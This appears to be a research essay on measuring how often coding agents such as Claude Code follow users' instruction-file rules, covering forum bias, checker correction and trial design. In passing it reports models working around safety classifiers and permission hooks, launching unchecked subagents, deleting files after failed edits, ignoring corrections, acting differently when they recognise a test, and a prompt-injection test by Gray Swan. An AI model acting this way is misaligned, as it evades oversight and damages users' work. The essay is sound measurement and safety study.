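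In another thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, users said the model had been impressive in its first days and then declined. A later reply announced that OpenAI had released a fix. The fix may not have addressed what these users experienced, but the announcement shows why someone who confidently answers that nothing has changed can be wrong.

Users' judgements of agents can be unreliable even without such changes. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from people's recorded coding sessions and used them to replay the sessions with other agents. Sixteen people predicted how three agents would rank on their own work, then ranked the replays without knowing which agent was which. Fourteen ranked the agents differently than they had predicted, and ten changed their first choice.

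Three agents can be ranked in six possible orders, so random guesses would have got the order wrong about 13 times out of 16 and the winner wrong about 11 times. The participants' predictions were about as accurate as random guesses. The test was hard, because each replay lasted at most three turns and a generally better agent can do worse on one short task. But people often form opinions about agents from samples just as small.

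Some users who disagree about which agent is best may both be right. When Kim and colleagues replayed 58 tasks with five models, GPT-6 Sol ranked first on tasks where none of the user's requests depended on what happened during the work, and fourth on tasks where some did. Claude Sonnet 5.5's ranks were the reverse. The groups were small and the users were simulated, so the exact ranks may not hold, but how a person works could well affect which agent seems to follow their instructions best.

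### Who posts

In the last step, users decide whether to post about their experience on a forum. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent and 10% of them have a bad experience. If 30% of those 100 people post about it, there will be 30 complaints. If 3% of the other 900 post something positive, there will be 27 positive posts. Complaints will then make up 53% of the 57 posts, although 90% of users had no bad experience.

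These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 10% of the satisfied users posted, complaints would make up only 25% of the posts. Satisfied users might even be more likely to post than dissatisfied ones, possibly just after a popular release. Complaints could then fall below 10% of posts, and the forum would make the agent look better than it is.

A rise in complaints is also ambiguous. If the share of users with a bad experience doubled to 20%, the forum would have 60 complaints and 24 positive posts. If the agent stayed the same but a news story about its supposed decline led twice as many unhappy users to post, the forum would have 60 complaints and 27 positive posts, and no reader would notice the difference. Complaints would also double if the number of users doubled.

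People may also be more likely to post about dramatic failures, because an agent that deletes a user's data makes a better story than one that skips a test. Of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues found, 90.50% only made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, and only 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. Someone who learns about agents from popular posts may therefore misjudge what a typical breach is like.

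### When the complaints were right

Companies should still take complaints seriously. A post is weak evidence of how often an agent fails, but it can be strong evidence that a particular fault exists, especially if it includes enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the failure.

Companies' own tests have repeatedly missed faults that users reported. During the server faults of 2025, Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025), partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that checks only the final result can miss them. Anthropic's privacy rules also made it harder for engineers to investigate individual complaints. In April 2026, Anthropic again credited users' reports and reproducible examples with allowing it to find and fix the faults in Claude Code.

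*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a growing number of complaints about Codex after OpenAI released a new model in September 2025. The Codex team saw no immediate sign of trouble in its own use or its main statistics. It made problems easier to report and linked each report to the conversation and hardware involved. Engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

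The team found several small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and results got worse when a session went through several compactions, which had become more common. When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and tried to recreate it, so an interruption could lose the file. The team also noted that more people were using Codex, and more often, which would have increased the number of complaints even if Codex itself had not changed.

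So users who reported problems were often right, but those who inferred that the whole product had steadily declined may have been wrong. One fault, which made the model switch languages mid-answer, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Someone with one session a day would see it less than once a year on average, and a few hundred test runs could easily miss it. Across all Codex users, though, it happened often enough for people to report it.

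## What a rigorous field measurement would require

A company can learn from complaints that a fault exists, but not how often its agent follows users' standing rules. To measure that, researchers first have to specify the users, rules, tasks and period, because "Claude Code's adherence rate" has no definite value without them. One usable definition is the probability that Claude Code follows a rule in the user's instruction file on a randomly chosen occasion when the rule applies, in paying users' coding work between January and March 2027.

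This definition still requires choosing whether to weight every opportunity or every user equally. In a group of eleven people, one heavy user might have 900 opportunities and an adherence rate of 95%, while the other ten have 10 opportunities each and a rate of 60%. Pooling all the opportunities gives 91.5%, but averaging over the eleven users gives about 63%. A company needs the pooled rate to estimate how many untested commits its customers produce, while the average over users better describes what a typical user experiences.

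### Dividing up the variation

To explain why users disagree, researchers need to know not just average adherence but how much it varies between users, and how much between rules, tasks, sessions and versions. Generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, divides variation in this way. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that grade language learners' answers. The scores should reflect differences between answers, but they can also vary with the prompt, model and run. The method separates variation between prompts, where some produce harsher grades for every answer, from interactions between prompts and answers, where changing the prompt changes which answers score best.

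In a study of conflicting reports, users take the place of the answers.

| Variation between | What a large share would mean |
|---|---|
| Users | Some people get better adherence whatever their rules and tasks |
| Rules | Some rules are harder for everyone |
| Tasks | Some kinds of work produce more breaches for everyone |
| Sessions | The same user has good and bad sessions with the same rules and kind of work |
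| Versions | Updates raise or lower adherence for everyone |
| Combinations of user and version | An update helps some users and harms others |
| What remains | The agent's own randomness, and differences nobody recorded |

Which of these matter depends on the question. An update that lowers everyone's adherence by five points can't explain why two people on the same version report different reliability, but it matters to someone who needs the agent to run tests before 95% of commits.

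*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) split the variation in benchmark scores by source and found that most of it came from differences among tasks and benchmarks, along with a large unexplained remainder. This held with any one model left out. But benchmarks measure task success and have no users, so the share of variation that comes from differences among users remains unknown.

In the field, users write their own rules. If one person's agent follows its rules 90% of the time and another's 60%, the cause could be the person or the rules, and more data on their separate rule files won't show which. A study therefore needs some rules that every participant uses in the same wording, alongside the rules they wrote themselves.

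### Counting opportunities and breaches

The researchers should write a register of rules before looking at any results. Otherwise they might drop a rule because its results look strange, or settle an unclear case in the agent's favour. An entry for the testing rule could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Run npm test before committing" |
| Applies when | The agent runs `git commit` |
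| Followed when | `npm test` finished after the agent's last change to the code and before the commit |
| Evidence | Tool log and file history |
| Recorded separately | Commits after a reminder, and attempts that a hook blocked |

The test of applicability matters as much as the test of compliance, because it determines the denominator.

A language model can draft the register, but people should check it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* reports that when two models classified the same instructions, they agreed only 74.8% of the time, and one kept accepting vague statements. The paper also reports that rules on the same topic seldom share a test. For example, one project's naming rules can require different styles for functions, types and files, so each rule needs its own check. If no working check exists for a rule, the study should leave the rule out and report how many rules of each kind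 it left out.

That study covered only finished commits, so it had to exclude most rules about process. A field study with access to tool logs could include them, since the logs record which commands ran and in what order. The agent's own account can't replace the logs. In Wu's experiment, Claude Code nearly always pointed out that the instruction file conflicted with the code, and then usually followed the file anyway. A researcher who read only the messages might have expected it not to follow the file.

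At each opportunity, the study should also record:

- the model that produced the response, the harness version and the effort level
- which instruction files had loaded, and whether the rule's text was in the context
- the number of tokens, user messages and compactions so far
- any reminder from the user and any outside check on the rule

McMillan, in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, stored a hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents) of every instruction file. If two sessions have the same hash, they almost certainly had the same file, so researchers can check for a match without reading the file.

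The model that answers may not be the one the user chose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives an extreme example. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested whether hidden instructions in a coding project could take control of Fable 5.1, and the attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time. But safety classifiers had diverted 95% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the result mostly measured that model. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

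Ordinary work triggers far fewer switches. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when the earlier Fable 5 launched, put the average at under 5% of sessions. But switches are easy to overlook because, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded them in a separate log event and not in the response, so evaluators had to search the logs.

A study should record the settings each run actually used, since these can differ from what the tester intended. In earlier tests, Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking" when the models were thinking. A default had changed, so thinking was on unless the tester turned it off.

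The participants should come from a random sample of active accounts, so that the study includes people who never complain. Some will decline, and they may differ from those who accept. If 200 of 1,000 invited users take part and their average adherence rate is 85%, but the other 800 would have averaged 75%, the true average is 77%. Researchers can't observe the 75%, but they can compare the two groups on data the vendor already has, such as frequency of use, and follow up with a small sample of those who declined.

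### A model with a term for each source of variation

Since each opportunity ends in either compliance or a breach, a suitable tool is a mixed logistic model. "Logistic" means that it predicts the odds of compliance, and "mixed" means that it combines effects of specific conditions with variation between groups such as users. If *p* is the probability that the agent follows the rule at a given opportunity, the model is:

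log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = baseline + place + continuation + place × continuation + user + rule + task + session + version

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The log-odds for a typical user, rule and task in one reference version, with the rule in the project file and a fresh session |
| Place | The change when the rule is in memory, or absent |
| Continuation | The change when the agent continues an old session |
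| Place × continuation | How much more, or less, continuing a session matters when the rule is in memory or absent |
| User | How far this user is above or below the typical user |
| Rule | How much easier or harder this rule is than the typical rule |
| Task | How much easier or harder it is to comply during this kind of task |
| Session | What the opportunities in one session have in common beyond all of that |
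| Version | How far this combination of model and harness version differs from the reference version |

The statistical model estimates how much instruction-following varies among users, rules, tasks and sessions. A study will usually cover too few versions of the agent to estimate the variation among them well, so it is better to estimate each version's effect separately. With enough data, researchers can add a term for each combination of user and version to see whether an update affected some users differently from others.

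McMillan used a smaller model of this kind, with terms for the run and the task, and estimated the variance between tasks at 0.310. If the agent follows a rule 64% of the time on a typical task, that variance implies a rate between 50% and 76% on about two-thirds of tasks. The estimate comes from only five tasks, so the real spread could be much larger or smaller.

The model's results describe a change's effect on a given user, which can differ from its effect on the average. If a change tripled the odds of compliance for everyone, a user at 50% would rise to 75%, and one at 90% would rise to 96%. Their average would rise from 70% to 86%, which multiplies the odds by only about 2.6. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which ran each medical case 20 times, reports plain percentages alongside its mixed model for this reason. A study of adherence should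 do the same, because few users think in log-odds.

### Why 10,000 observations may be worth 926

Opportunities from the same user aren't independent, because the user's instruction file, project and habits affect all of them. The fiftieth observation of one user therefore adds much less information than the first observation of a new one. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than any two outcomes overall, to 1, when they are identical. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to measure how consistently an agent performs when it repeats the same task.

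If every user contributes *m* opportunities, the variance of the estimated average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 200 users, 50 opportunities each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 10,000 observations therefore provide as much information as about 10,000 ÷ 10.8 = 926 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of about 3.3, the square root of the design effect. If the adherence rate is 80%, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points if the observations were independent.

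Observing the same users for longer barely helps. If each user had 500 opportunities, the study would have 100,000 observations, equivalent to 992 independent ones. Spreading the original 10,000 observations over 1,000 users would make them equivalent to about 3,570 independent ones.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. For a single rule it could be much higher, since agents follow many rules either always or never. If outcomes for one user's rule had a correlation of 0.8, observing 50 occasions would give little more information than observing one. A study should therefore cover many users and many rules, even if that means observing each rule only a few times.

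### Correcting an imperfect checker

People can't score hundreds of thousands of opportunities by hand, so a program or a language model has to do most of the checking, and it will make mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for these mistakes with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

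*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula from the two ways a case can pass. Either the agent complied and the checker correctly passed it, or the agent broke the rule and the checker missed the breach. If *θ* is the true adherence rate, then:

apparent rate = (share of compliant cases passed × *θ*) + (share of breaches passed × (1 − *θ*))

Solving for *θ* gives:

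*θ* = (apparent rate − share of breaches passed) ÷ (share of compliant cases passed − share of breaches passed)

A checker that passes 98% of compliant cases but also 40% of breaches might report an adherence rate of 85%. The corrected rate is (0.85 − 0.40) ÷ (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.78, or 78%. In 1,000 opportunities, there would be about 776 compliant cases, of which 760 pass, and 224 breaches, of which 90 pass, making 850 passes. The checker would report 150 breaches, about a third fewer than the actual 224.

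*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction works badly when the checker can hardly tell compliance from a breach, because the denominator is then close to zero. With the checker above, a one-point error in the apparent rate moves the corrected rate by 1.7 points. If the checker passed 80% of breaches, the same error would move it by 5.6 points.

Researchers need a sample of cases scored by people to estimate the checker's error rates. If the true adherence rate is 78%, a random sample of 200 opportunities will contain about 44 breaches. With so few breaches, an estimate that the checker passes 40% of them will have a margin of error of about 14 points. The study should therefore have people score extra cases that are likely to be breaches, and give those cases less weight in the calculation to correct for their overrepresentation.

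*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to carry this uncertainty into the final result. GPT-5.4 judged whether two items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. In a sample of 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then recalculated the corrected result 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random selection of whole papers and new error rates consistent with the sample. A study of adherence could randomly select users in the same way, keeping each user's data together, which would also account for the correlation within that data.

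The formula assumes the checker makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere. If two agents appear to follow a rule 85% of the time, but the checker passes 40% of one agent's breaches and 60% of the other's, their true rates are 78% and 66%. This could easily happen with a checker that reads the agent's summary, since some agents describe their failures more convincingly than others. The researchers should therefore estimate the error rates separately for each agent and type of rule.

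They should also use the same checking model throughout. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same material and found that, on average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences in what they were scoring. The rest depended on the model. Changing the checker halfway through a study could therefore look like a change in the agent. A simple program avoids this problem where it can do the checking, as with the testing rule.

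### Why observation cannot separate the causes

Even with perfect records, comparing users who made different choices can mislead. People might use a project file mainly for ordinary conventions and memory mainly for corrections, which tend to go against the agent's defaults. Suppose the agent follows conventions 95% of the time and corrections 50% of the time, regardless of where the rules are stored. If conventions make up 80% of the rules in files but only 20% of those in memory, the adherence rate will be 86% for files and 59% for memory, even though location has no effect.

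The mixed model can adjust for this if the researchers have recorded which rules are corrections, but not for things they haven't recorded, such as how clearly each user explains a task. Adding more variables can also make the estimate less accurate. For example, a rule in memory may fail because Claude never opens the note, so comparing only the cases in which the text had loaded would remove much of the effect the analysis was meant to measure.

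### A randomised trial within users

Random assignment avoids these problems because it breaks the link between a condition and the people or tasks that usually go with it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two stores, CLAUDE.md files and Claude's own notes. A trial could test both and include periods without the rule. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

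| Where the rule is | Fresh session | Continued session |
|---|---|---|
| Project file | 85% | 80% |
| Memory | 75% | 55% |
| Absent | 40% | 40% |

Subtracting the bottom row gives the rule's effect, which is 45 points for the project file in a fresh session but only 15 for memory in a continued one. The gap between file and memory grows from 10 points in fresh sessions to 25 in continued ones, so in this example long sessions would mostly be a problem for people who rely on memory.

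Each user would spend one two-week block on each of the three rows, and the researchers would assign equal numbers of users to each of the six possible orders. Before each task, software would randomly assign the user to start a new session or continue an earlier one from the same block. A session from an earlier block may still have the rule in its context. The continued session should also be long enough to matter, for example at least 100,000 tokens. For memory, the researchers would have to decide whether to put the rule in the index, which always loads, or in a detailed note.

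Comparing users with themselves makes the trial much more precise. If 100 users have the rule in a file and another 100 have it in memory, with 50 opportunities each and a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points. If all 200 users spend half their opportunities in each condition, it falls to about 1.4 points. (This assumes that the effect is the same for everyone and that opportunities are otherwise independent. Both margins would be larger in practice.)

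The main weakness of this design is carry-over, when one block affects the next. A rule about the format of responses leaves examples in the code, and agents copy existing code so readily that they might keep following the rule after it is removed. Claude's notes can also remain on disk. The study software should delete the trial notes between blocks and, where possible, use rules that leave no trace in the project, such as the one about running tests. To check for remaining carry-over, the researchers can measure how often the agent follows the rule when it is absent, and compare users who started without the rule with users who had it first. A higher rate in the second group means that some carry-over remains.

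A condition can also change how many opportunities an agent has to follow or break a rule. An agent that avoids committing, for example, can't break a rule about commits. In McMillan's experiment, Opus 4.7 asked a question instead of writing code in 18% of sessions with an instruction file and 40% of sessions without one. Its adherence rate covered only the sessions in which it wrote code. A field trial should therefore report the number of opportunities per task in each condition.

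### Edits, updates and consent

Users will want to change their rules during the study, most likely after a run of breaches, when adherence would probably have improved even without a change. The simplest solution is to lock the wording of the trial rules and let people edit everything else. Each edited rule gets a new entry in the register, and the researchers match every opportunity to the version in force at the time, as *Do They Do as They Are Told?* did with commits. If someone removes a trial rule anyway, the main analysis should still count them in their assigned condition, because excluding them would remove the people most annoyed by the rule from its results.

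Product updates are harder to control. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and replaced it ten weeks later. A twelve-week trial that began with Fable 5.1 would have covered both versions.

Small updates can also affect the results. suwa_nobu reports in *新しく作ったファイルに、そのフォルダの CLAUDE.md は効いていなかった。直った今も指示は書いた後に届く* that on 2 October, Claude Code 2.1.288 fixed a fault that had kept a subfolder's instruction file from loading when Claude wrote a new file there. Researchers whose study started in September might have credited this improvement to their own treatment.

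Researchers can't always freeze the harness version. McMillan used version 2.1.92 for two models but had to use 2.1.123 for Opus 4.7. The newer version turned on adaptive thinking by default, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of thinking. In a field trial, random order offers some protection because each update will reach people in all three blocks at about the same time. Researchers can then compare conditions within each version.

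Session logs contain private code, passwords and sometimes other people's data. Much of the scoring could therefore happen on the user's own computer, which would send back only the verdicts, settings and hashes. People would still have to read some sessions to calibrate the checker, which would require specific permission from the user and often from an employer. thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who uses Fable has to accept that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days, but accepting that condition of service does not count as agreeing to take part in an experiment.

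Participants should also know that a rule will sometimes be missing, even if they don't know when. No trial should remove a rule that prevents serious damage, such as one against deleting a live database, so trials will provide little evidence about such rules.

### What each source of data can establish

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public logs | Which kinds of breach happen in real work, and how users react | Breaches nobody mentioned, and users who don't publish logs |
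| Vendor telemetry | Rates for a large and varied population, by version | Why the rates differ, unless the vendor assigns conditions at random |
| Controlled experiments | Whether a particular change affects adherence on the tasks tested | How often the same situation arises in real use |
| A single user's log | That user's adherence rate for rules that apply often | Rare rules and other people's experience |

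Public logs often lack details that a rigorous measurement needs, such as which agent and model the developer used. Of the 12,231 sessions with editor-based agents that Tang and colleagues collected, 8,631 don't identify the agent. One of their two sources never records the model. In the other, Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses the researchers could attribute, which left too little variety to compare models. The sources also differ in consent, since developers opted in to one collection, while the researchers gathered the other from files that people had left in public repositories.

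Vendors have the best data, since they can see the exact version and any switch of model, and could draw a random sample of users, but they tend to publish results on other questions. Anthropic's September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier models. That finding comes from an automated audit using constructed scenarios, and the company's alignment tests focus on the model rather than on Claude Code or its other products.

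The card also includes figures from monitoring Anthropic's own internal use. In fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission hook, or started subagents with permission checks turned off. This rate covers all completions, most of which probably gave the model no reason to do any of these things, so it doesn't show how often the model does them when it has a reason. If a reason came up once in 1,000 completions, a rate of 0.01% would mean that the model acted on it one time in ten.

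Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives five examples of how the model falls short of human researchers, with three labelled "ignored correction" and one "instruction following failure". These confirm that such failures happen at the company that makes the model, but five selected examples can't show how often they happen.

Models may also behave differently in experiments and audits when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantial choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this made the model behave better or worse. A field trial on people's real work avoids most of this uncertainty because it has no artificial scenario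 for the model to recognise.

A single user's log can still be informative. Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Memory Reminds; Only Runtime Checks Enforce* (2026), an AI-written article, describes the records of Victor Del Puerto, who runs a small engineering firm in Paraguay. Since 2 September, his agent's memory had contained a warning about a mistake with quotation marks in commands. The agent made that mistake on 17 September and twice more within two hours. It opened a relevant note after at most 23.6% of the reminders that pointed to one. This is good evidence that the agent often left notes unread, but the percentage isn't an adherence rate, because an agent can open a note and ignore it, or do the right thing without opening it.

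A user can run a small trial by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to put a rule in the project file that day. After a few dozen days, comparing how often the agent followed the rule with and without it in the file will show whether the file has a large effect for that person and rule.

### What a user report should state

Few users will ever do this, but a short report can still be comparable with other people's if it states:

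- the product and version, the model that answered, and the effort level
- the exact wording of the rule, where it is kept, and whether it had loaded
- how many times the rule applied, and how many times the agent followed it without a reminder
- how the user checked, and whether a hook or other outside check was active
- the dates, the kind of work, the number of sessions, and whether any had gone through compaction

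The user should choose the dates in advance, because someone who starts counting after a bad day has already selected a bad result.

For example, a user might write: "I used Claude Code 2.1.288 with Opus 5 at high effort from 5 to 30 October to build new features for a web shop. I used no hooks. The rule 'Run npm test before committing' was in the project's main CLAUDE.md, and `/context` listed the file. The agent made 50 commits in 12 sessions, two of which included a compaction. According to the tool log, it ran the tests before 45 of the commits without a reminder and before two more after a reminder."

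The unprompted adherence rate is 90%. If the commits were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 79% to 96%, and it would be wider if breaches came in clusters. A second user who reported 30 out of 50 would have a rate of 60%, with an interval of about 46% to 72%. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap, and the two users could compare the rest of their reports to see what else differed.
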